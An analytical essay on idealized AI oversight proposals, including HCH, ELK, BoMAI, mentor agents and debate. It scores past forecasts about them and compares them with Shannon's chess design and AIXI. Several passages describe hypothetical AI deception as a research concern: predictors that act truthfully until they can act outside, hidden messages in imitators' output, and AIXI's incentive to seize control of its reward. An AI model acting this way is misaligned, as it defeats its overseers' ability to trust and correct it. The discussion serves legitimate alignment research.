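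Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for a related worry. The shortest program that predicts an operator well might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve, discover that someone is using their output for predictions, and predict accurately until they have a chance to influence the outside world. Cohen argued that a program which predicts well and then deceives should need a longer description than one that only predicts well. Christiano and Wei Dai were not persuaded, because the beings could work out good shortcuts, while a model without such beings would have to include the shortcuts in its description. Cohen conceded the point, putting the chance that goal-directed beings of this kind would dominate his first prior at about one in five, which he considered very high.

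In May 2019 he changed the prior in response to Christiano's objection. By the time the paper appeared at AAAI in February 2020, he had replaced it again with one that penalizes memory. Critics had found a fault in an agent that nobody could run and helped remove it, but they could not show that the new version was free of similar faults. The memory assumption remains an open question.

Another of Wei Dai's objections would apply even if BoMAI worked as designed. BoMAI might get high rewards by persuading the operator of a worldview in which it deserves them. The operator could later spread that view outside, although BoMAI would gain nothing from this. Cohen replied that extreme side effects seemed unlikely when nothing was selecting for them, but agreed he could not rule them out. He also went from claiming in the first version that the agent was "benign" in the limit to claiming in the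 revised title only that it was unambitious.

BoMAI has not become practical since then. Cohen's later papers prove theorems about other ideal agents, and the experiment with Mixtral in 2024 tested a common safeguard for language models, not an approximation of BoMAI. The hope for safe approximations had no deadline, so it has not failed, but after seven years little supports it.

### Four questions instead of one

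Cohen and Christiano meant different things by competitiveness. Cohen defined it as usefulness per unit of computation. Christiano thought the main problem was that BoMAI would give answers that looked good to a human, and that its users would fall behind people whose AI advisers gave answers that were actually good.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020) compares, on four criteria, proposals that developers might carry out with current machine learning. Training competitiveness is whether a developer can train the system at a reasonable cost compared with its rivals, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system does as well as theirs. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is a good one, and inner alignment is whether the trained model really pursues it.

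These terms distinguish the different things critics had meant in earlier disputes by "it won't work". Yudkowsky's objection about 14 million days of human thought concerned training competitiveness. Christiano guessed in 2016 that a predictor version of HCH would be less capable than its predictor, which is a problem of performance competitiveness. A tree of good people that carries out a bad plan is a failure of outer alignment, and a trained imitator that hides messages in its output is a failure of inner alignment. A proposal can meet any three of these criteria and fail the fourth. Hubinger said that earlier work had mostly looked at one proposal at a time or focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment.

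### The odds that ELK's authors gave

In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change how he and his two colleagues saw the problem. The three did not all agree, but as a group they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by seeing more clearly what makes ELK difficult.

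They had some reason for this. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of their penalties seemed to do that in the simplest cases, and it was no longer clear to them whether there was a fundamental difficulty at all. If they did get stuck, they expected to be in a very different position by then.

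Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The 25% forecast scores 0.0625 if major progress did not come and 0.5625 if it did. The 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, and it has no deadline. Finding a solution would settle whether one is possible, which no number of failed strategies could do.

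Whether the 25% forecast came true depends on what counts as major progress. Christiano and colleagues gave a partial definition, writing that a counterexample that cleanly captured the fundamental difficulty would count. The 2022 contest produced many new strategies and objections, but nobody won the largest prize, and a reader who reviewed the report afterward still called ELK an open problem. On a strict reading, then, the forecast event did not happen. But in November 2022 ARC proposed anomaly detection based on formal explanations, which someone could reasonably call a qualitative change of picture. The group's forecast for the end of 2022 is even vaguer, because it allowed for progress in either of two opposite directions and set no threshold for significant progress.

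Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment lacked good feedback loops and was too weakly connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues shared much of this concern, and suspected many questions in alignment theory would turn out to be badly posed. They thought their own method avoided this problem because they used only strategies and counterexamples they believed they could make precise, and treated it as a failure when they could not.

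That tests whether an argument is consistent, but not whether real networks behave like the imagined ones, and the doubters were right about this limitation. ARC's current work on random networks gives firmer feedback, but on a different question, and there is no evidence that the doubters changed ARC's mind.

In the online discussion of the report, one participant understood MIRI's researchers to be quite sceptical that worst-case ELK had a solution. Another asked whether there was any evidence that the problem was decidable. No proof has settled either doubt.

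In the report, Christiano and colleagues also warned that there might be no safe way to train assistants with amplification or similar methods such as debate. Amplification had not been refuted, but Christiano, who designed it, had spent some time looking for obstacles to these methods and now thought the most severe ones would remain even if the methods worked.

### Soares and the missing bets, 2022

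By 2022, language models such as GPT-3 could imitate a great deal of human writing, evidence that Yudkowsky had not had in 2018. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that most alignment plans missed the hard part of the problem. He added that MIRI had never expected difficulty getting GPT-3 to give good answers to simple ethical questions.

Christiano partly agreed, but thought that Yudkowsky's earlier remarks on imitation looked much worse than they had in 2018. He thought inexact imitations of people would likely do useful work, and broadly share human common sense about what one ought to do, well before they became dangerous. He said it was not clear that they would keep these qualities when many of them worked together, but he thought they probably would. Another participant objected that saying what one ought to do is different from doing it, and that a good imitation of people would include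 their hypocrisy.

Soares doubted that a group of harmless reasoners could divide up the work of a real mathematical insight without the group as a whole becoming dangerous, though he thought there had been little evidence either way. Whether this is possible is the central question about HCH. It was as open in 2022 as when Yudkowsky asked about Hessian-free optimization, and later trees of language-model calls have not settled it.

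Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view "until the end of days". He argued that if Soares expected powerful AI to be unable to explain its plans, each system that could do so had to count against him at least slightly. Soares partly agreed. He said he lost a few points every day to people who had predicted steady progress, but he did not think the ratios were large.

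Small losses can add up, though. If Christiano's view gave each month's advance a probability of 95% and Soares's view gave it 90%, four years of such advances would favour Christiano's view by (0.95 / 0.90)⁴⁸, or about 13 to 1. These probabilities are invented, and the actual ratio can't be calculated because neither man wrote down real ones.

In his one fairly definite forecast, Soares said he would be surprised if tools like GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, improved smoothly until they could program projects as complex as Twitter with no human help. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported that AI wrote at least 75% of their new code. That is much of the progress Soares doubted, but it does not quite meet his condition, because people still direct and review much of the work. Even if the forecast failed completely, it would not settle whether a tree of language models can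 be trusted, because the forecast is about what the models can do.

### Wentworth on splitting up problems, 2022

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the whole idea of splitting problems among many people. Ought had stopped its trials by then, and he drew mainly on existing organizations, so his argument is more an explanation of known difficulties than a prediction. He saw a major limit in credit assignment, the task of working out which of a large group's many contributions caused a bad result.

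Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH, asked how organizations could show that it would fail. He argued that members of an organization compete for credit and have reasons to mislead each other, whereas the copies of one person in HCH share the same goals. He did not find it obvious what would still go wrong without those conflicts and with unlimited free labour.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they had plenty of coordination problems. He also expected copies to mislead each other unintentionally, because people tend to play down evidence against their own answers. An answer that arrives without the contrary evidence looks stronger, so it is more likely to be passed up the tree. The same is true of an answer from someone who blames a failed prediction on another branch.

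Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about take-away food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk in millionths of an infection and paid the house $1 for each millionth. The negotiations became much shorter. The residents had been honest before, but had found it hard to learn by talking how much a risk affected the others, and they could now see this from the price. Wei Dai replied that slow and detailed communication need not be a problem for a tree with unlimited labour.

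That reply works for the ideal HCH but not for any approximation, because approximations have limited labour. Someone else suggested that 90% or 99% of the copies could work on checking, incentives and training, and the rest on the original question. Wentworth pointed out that the tree would have to do this work too, which he thought was about as hard as alignment itself. His evidence from start-ups is more relevant to teams of different people, such as Ought's participants, than to identical copies, because no organization has been made up of identical copies.

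### The record to October 2026

| Who and when | Judgment | Kind of claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, January 2016 | HCH is an ideal that nobody can reach | Cannot run as written | Still true, and follows from the definition |
| Christiano, January 2016 | The learner version will probably match its learner; the predictor and market versions will not match theirs | Forecast about approximations | Untested |
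| Yudkowsky, March 2018 | Amplification needs an aligned superintelligence to begin with | No useful approximation | Open; useful inexact imitations arrived, but no tree shown to preserve a person's judgment |
| Yudkowsky, March 2018 | One-day workers may be unable to make real discoveries together | Wrong even if run | Untested; no agreed task |
| Christiano, November 2018 | Ten levels might get from no calculus to general relativity | Forecast about a finite tree | Too vague to score, and too expensive to test |
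| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | BoMAI is intractable but may inform safe approximations | Cannot run as written; hope for approximations | Still intractable; no tested approximation; hope too vague to score |
| Christiano, 2019 | The first prior would behave strangely for any realistic time | Wrong even if run | Cohen accepted this and changed the prior |
| Wei Dai, 2019 | BoMAI might give its operator harmful ideas that then spread | Wrong even if run | Untested |
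| Christiano, December 2021 | 50% that worst-case ELK has a solution | Forecast about whether a solution exists | Open; no deadline |
| Christiano, December 2021 | 25% for major progress within a year | Forecast about research | Too vague to score; "no" on a strict reading |
| Christiano and colleagues, December 2021 | Significant progress or clarity by the end of 2022 | Forecast about research | Too vague to score |
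| Machine learning researchers, by December 2021 | Alignment theory lacks good feedback | Doubt about the method of research | Partly borne out for ELK; ARC now works on a problem with firmer checks |
| Soares, 2022 | Harmless reasoners probably cannot share out the work of deep insight | No useful approximation | Open; too vague to score |
| Soares, 2022 | Fully automated programming of complex projects would be a surprise | Forecast about language models | Evidence has moved against him; exact condition disputable |
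| Wentworth, 2022 | Large groups cannot tell which contributions to trust or blame | Wrong even if run; mostly an explanation after the event | Untested with identical copies |

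## Which features marked these proposals, tested against designs that later ran

Since most of the forecasts about HCH, ELK and the AIXI-based agents remain open, they offer little help in judging the next idealized proposal. But a reader can examine a design on the day it appears, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The history of these proposals suggests six possible warning signs:

- An infinite or incomputable step: the procedure never ends, or it needs a value that no program can compute.
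- No informative small version: there is no setting, such as depth or number of participants, at which a cheap version gives evidence about the full one.
- Hidden success: nobody can tell whether the design worked without already having the ability it is meant to supply.
- A fragile guarantee: the main argument for the design no longer applies once a developer replaces an ideal part with an affordable one.
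- A borrowed solution: the design works only if somebody solves a different open problem.
- An undefined central term: the condition for success uses a word that the designers cannot yet define.

### Rating the four proposals

| Feature | HCH, 2016 | ELK strategies, 2021 | BoMAI, 2019 | Mentor agents, 2020 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite or incomputable step | Yes: every copy can consult another | No: training a reporter is a finite computation | Yes: a world-model may run forever between episodes | Yes for the 2026 agent; for the 2020 agent it depends on the list of models |
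| No informative small version | Partly: depth is adjustable, but people can already judge most answers from a shallow tree | Yes: where people can check the vault, both reporters give the same answers | Yes: a weak agent cannot seize power, whatever its design | Partly: small games can test deferral, but only for dangers the designers thought of |
| Hidden success | Partly: an answer key can test a tree, but there is none for what a machine should do | Yes: nobody can grade answers about facts hidden from people | Yes: good behaviour does not reveal which world-model the agent will choose next | Partly: a log shows who first caused a named event, but not how the agent will treat unnamed ones |
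| Fragile guarantee | Yes: the argument needs exact copies of a trusted person | No: no strategy had a guarantee to lose | Yes: the theorems need the true world on the agent's list | Yes: these theorems need it too |
| Borrowed solution | Yes: a way to train faithful imitators | Yes: a way to handle predictors that learn internally | Yes: practical general intelligence | Yes: practical Bayesian reasoning |
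| Undefined central term | Partly: some ways of asking questions leave HCH without a unique answer | Yes: "knows" | Partly: "benign" depends on the "state of the real world" | No: an event is anything that a suitable program can detect |

Some of these ratings are open to dispute. BoMAI's safety theorem is less mathematical than it looks, because its definition of a benign world-model refers to features of the real world. Cohen and colleagues set aside the question of what the state of the real world is and assumed that it has a definite set of possible values. They wrote that defining even "the value of the reward provided to BoMAI since its last action" exactly would be an enormous project, though possible in principle. This gap is smaller than ELK's, because people can recognize a reward in an ordinary case without the exact definition.

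The mentor agents get a "partly" for hidden success because some of their claims are much easier to confirm than others. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent's confidence in a statement like "all future rewards will be non-negative" can grow more slowly than any computable function, while its confidence in the same statement about the near future typically becomes high much sooner. Similarly, a month of good behaviour gives human observers decent evidence about tomorrow, but they may have no useful way to work out how long they must watch before good behaviour is evidence about all time.

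Cohen and Hutter were also open about borrowing solutions. They expected that once researchers found good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning, "that rising tide will lift this boat". They also hoped that practical versions of pessimism might preserve the theorems' results in practice, or perhaps even in theory.

### Chess by exhaustive search

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a machine that would play perfectly but that nobody could use. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards to find which first moves force a win or a draw. The search must end because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves.

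A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His figures work out to about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

In the same paper he gave up perfect play and asked for a skilful game, perhaps like that of a good human player. His simpler program looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula:

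f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m.

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p refer to kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w to doubled, backward or isolated pawns, and m to legal moves. Suppose White has an extra rook, while Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn. White also has five more legal moves and one more doubled pawn. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, a small advantage for White.

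The program gives each of White's moves the lowest score that Black can reach in reply, and it picks the move with the highest score. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

The search depth is adjustable. Shannon gave the computing time for searching three moves by each side, assuming one microsecond per position, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

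| Moves ahead for each side | Positions to score | Time to choose a move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 1,000 billion | 12 days |

People can test how well a chess program plays at any search depth, or with no search at all, by playing against it. Shannon played a few games against a strategy that chose legal moves at random, and generally won in four or five moves.

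He also saw a flaw in his simpler program. If it stops in the middle of an exchange of queens, for example, it counts White as a queen ahead just before Black takes the queen back. He therefore proposed following captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position settled down, and ignoring pointless variations. He cited as a model an experiment in which a chess master examined 16 variations and only 44 positions before choosing a move.

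According to *Computer Chess and Search*, a history of the field, Shannon's paper was the basis for most early chess programs, and the first full working program was reported in 1958. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Shannon's 1950 chess design had two of the warning signs. Limiting the search depth removed the guarantee of perfect play, and Shannon thought that any principle in his formula probably had exceptions in particular positions. The design also depended on faster computers and on search methods not yet invented, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. Neither problem stopped the work, because even a crude formula on a slow machine could play some chess, and each improvement made it play better.

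### Debate with a limited judge

Debate is a closer comparison, because it is also an oversight proposal and Christiano helped devise it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers while a human decides which was more truthful and useful. In theory, with perfect debaters, which nobody can build, a judge who can solve only problems in the class P can settle any question in PSPACE, the class that weak HCH reached in Hubinger's first proof.

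The debate paper included a small experiment, which Christiano's 2016 post on HCH did not. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, an image classifier, saw only those pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when six pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them.

Researchers later used the same idea with text, letting debaters read a story that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human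 judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges reached 76%, compared with 48% without help.

These are good results, but they come from hiding a story from the judge, and the long-term problem is a gap in ability rather than information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than alone on tasks where a text was hidden from them, but results were mixed on tasks where they had the same information as the debaters.

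Debate shares several of HCH's weaknesses. Its guarantee fails with imperfect debaters, as happened with the obfuscated argument about a prime number, and nobody has the correct answers to the questions people will eventually need it for most. But its designers had an informative small version to run on the day of publication, because they could make the judge weaker, or show the judge less, and measure whether debate compensated.

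### AIXI as a game player

AIXI shows that whether a design can be computed is separate from whether its success can be measured, two features that the other examples tend to mix. AIXI is incomputable, unlike Shannon's search, which was finite. Yet anyone could measure the success of the 2011 approximation by Veness and colleagues by adding up its rewards. According to Nate Soares's 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, published by MIRI, the founders of DeepMind counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis on this theory among four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

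BoMAI has much the same mathematical core as AIXI, but it is also meant not to seek power outside its room. A small version of AIXI that earns more reward than its rivals shows a little of what the full agent would do, but a small version of BoMAI may leave the outside world alone only because it is too weak to affect it. Both ideals are incomputable, so incomputability cannot explain why AIXI led to programs that people could score and BoMAI did not.

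### The case for solving the expensive version first

Researchers who recommend starting by assuming unlimited computing power often cite Shannon's work on chess. In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a solution unbounded if it would work only on an impossibly large computer, and bounded if it would work on a real one. Chess had an unbounded solution 47 years before a bounded one beat the world champion.

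Edgar Allan Poe's mistake about chess shows what the unbounded solution contributed. In 1836 he correctly concluded that a supposed chess-playing machine had a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from another. His argument fails because a machine can use a search tree to consider all the possible moves without knowing which one will come. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess shortcut before understanding such trees.

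To find similar gaps in AI safety, Soares suggested imagining a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Known brute-force methods can maximize a score supplied from outside. They test every program that might be producing the score, without looking inside any of them. To maximize diamond, the computer would have to look inside its model of the world and find the carbon atoms, even if the model later replaced atoms with something more fundamental. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification in 2014, seven years before it became central to ELK.

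ELK was therefore at an earlier stage than chess was in 1950. A bigger computer would have improved Shannon's program, but it would not have helped Christiano and colleagues work out how to recognize the direct translator. They had not defined "knows", and without a definition nobody could write even an impractical program to test for it.

Yudkowsky warned that such gaps can be hard to notice on paper. He imagined a theory of chess based on the "ideal goodness" of each move. A programmer could write the code that displays the board and accepts moves, use random numbers as placeholders for goodness, and only then discover that nobody had explained how to calculate it. An extra, undefined term that covers everything the theorist does not understand can also hide a gap. Yudkowsky thought people could learn to catch these mistakes by trying to write rough code on a whiteboard, though he accepted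 that other errors are more likely to survive when nobody can run the program.

### When removing the cost removes the problem

Assuming unlimited computing power can also make a hard question trivial. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes an example from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel, who asked how to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, a computer with unlimited power can check all 2ⁿ possible strings. But for n = 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹ strings, so the interesting question is whether a much faster method exists. A general form of that question, the P versus NP problem, is still open.

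A brute-force solution may also reveal little about the practical one. A program can sort 20 numbers by trying the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders until it finds the right one. Merge sort, a standard method, sorts short lists and combines them, and needs at most 69 comparisons. Someone who knew only the first method would understand what sorting means but have few clues about how to do it efficiently.

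Yudkowsky gave an example from AI safety in which researchers ask how an AI could build a successor that keeps its goals, and assume that the AI can simulate the successor exactly. This assumption makes the successor easy to predict, but it requires the AI to be larger than its successor. It therefore does not explain how an AI could trust a successor as capable as itself, which was the original question. In his view, when a paper is too easy to write, its assumptions may have removed the difficulty.

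Readers of Soares's post thought the Jupiter-sized computer might have a similar effect. One suspected that the diamond problem came from imagining a machine like AIXI, with one true model of the world. A machine with limited resources would have to switch between rough and detailed models from the start, so its design would already include links between them. Another reader compared AI with computer graphics, where engineers choose between approximations by experiment, and recommended testing safety on many weak systems first. Soares replied that the expert systems of the 1970s had also looked like unavoidable collections of special cases, until better theories of probability replaced a whole class of them. The reader answered that such systems had still dominated most fields for decades.

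A similar exchange took place in the online discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*. A commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before machines were more capable, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable. The respondent defended the comparison with chess but conceded that a practical chess program is much easier to write with a real computer. Soares and Fallenstein also accepted that applications had often come before theory, but argued that this order is too dangerous when mistakes can be fatal.

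Analysis that assumes unlimited computing power or labour is a good way to find out what an agent stands to gain from bad behaviour, but it is much weaker at showing whether limited supervisors would catch it. Unlimited computing power doesn't remove AIXI's reason to seize control of its reward, and may even make it easier for AIXI to find a plan for doing so. Cohen and Hutter could therefore study caution as a problem that remains difficult "even if the agent were allowed arbitrary computing power". In HCH, however, unlimited labour removes much of what makes supervision hard. Its endless tree can check every possible factor of a 600-digit number, while any real group of supervisors has to choose a few places to look.

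### Which features separate the cases

| Feature | Chess, 1950 | Debate, 2018 | AIXI as a game player | Separates these from the four proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite or incomputable step | No | No, but perfect play is infeasible | Yes | No |
| No informative small version | No | No | No | Best of the six; clear for ELK and BoMAI, partial for HCH and the mentor agents |
| Hidden success | No | Partly | No | Mostly, but debate rates the same as HCH |
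| Fragile guarantee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borrowed solution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undefined central term | No | No: the judge's verdict decides | No | Clearly marks only ELK |

An infinite step proves that nobody can run a design as written, but it doesn't reliably distinguish these proposals from designs that led to working programs. ELK had no such step, and AIXI had one and still led to working programs. An enormous finite step is also little different in practice from an infinite one, since a program that needs 10⁹⁰ years to choose a chess move is unusable.

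Losing a guarantee and borrowing a solution are too common to be useful warnings by themselves, since almost any ambitious design needs something that does not exist yet. The consequences of a partial solution are more informative. A program with a mediocre chess formula loses some games, and programmers can learn from the losses what to improve. But people checking a mediocre imitation of a trusted person might miss its worst faults, and a world-model missing from BoMAI's list could make the agent unsafe without lowering its reward.

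The lack of an informative small version best separates the groups, especially when combined with hidden success. To check for both, a reader can ask what a small version would measure and whether the same measurement would still indicate success at full size. In chess, winning more games means playing better at any search depth. For BoMAI, an agent's lack of interest in the outside world is almost no evidence of success unless the agent could influence that world.

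HCH is a borderline case. Its depth is adjustable, researchers tested shallow trees on questions with known answers, and its ratings are close to debate's. Part of the apparent difference between the two comes from how people name the experiments. A trial with imperfect debaters is still called debate, but one with imperfect copies is called amplification or factored cognition rather than HCH. If "HCH" covered every tree of people or models, it would belong with the designs that later ran.

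### Few cases and known outcomes

These seven designs can suggest a test but cannot validate it, because the six features come from proposals whose fate was already known. Computer chess is famous partly because it succeeded, and the comparison omits idealized designs that failed and were forgotten. It also omits any that had all the warning signs and worked anyway.

Even an honest search for patterns can find one by chance. A meaningless feature that marks four of the seven designs at random has a 1 in 35 chance of marking exactly the four oversight proposals under study. With six independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the two groups perfectly is about 16%. None of the real features did so, and bias could easily affect the choice between "yes" and "partly".

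The designs have also had very different amounts of time to develop. The first full chess program came eight years after the design was proposed, and a program beat the world champion after 47 years. By October 2026, HCH was more than ten years old, BoMAI was seven, ELK was not quite five, and the newest mentor agent was six months old. If BoMAI took as long as chess did, its greatest success would come in 2066.

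A fairer test would start with every idealized oversight proposal published in some period, including obscure ones. Several people who did not know the outcomes would rate each proposal from its original text, and the researchers would check how often the raters agreed. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a successful approximation and how many years to allow for one. Hubinger's 2020 overview already lists eleven proposals, though the list would need more that nobody could run.
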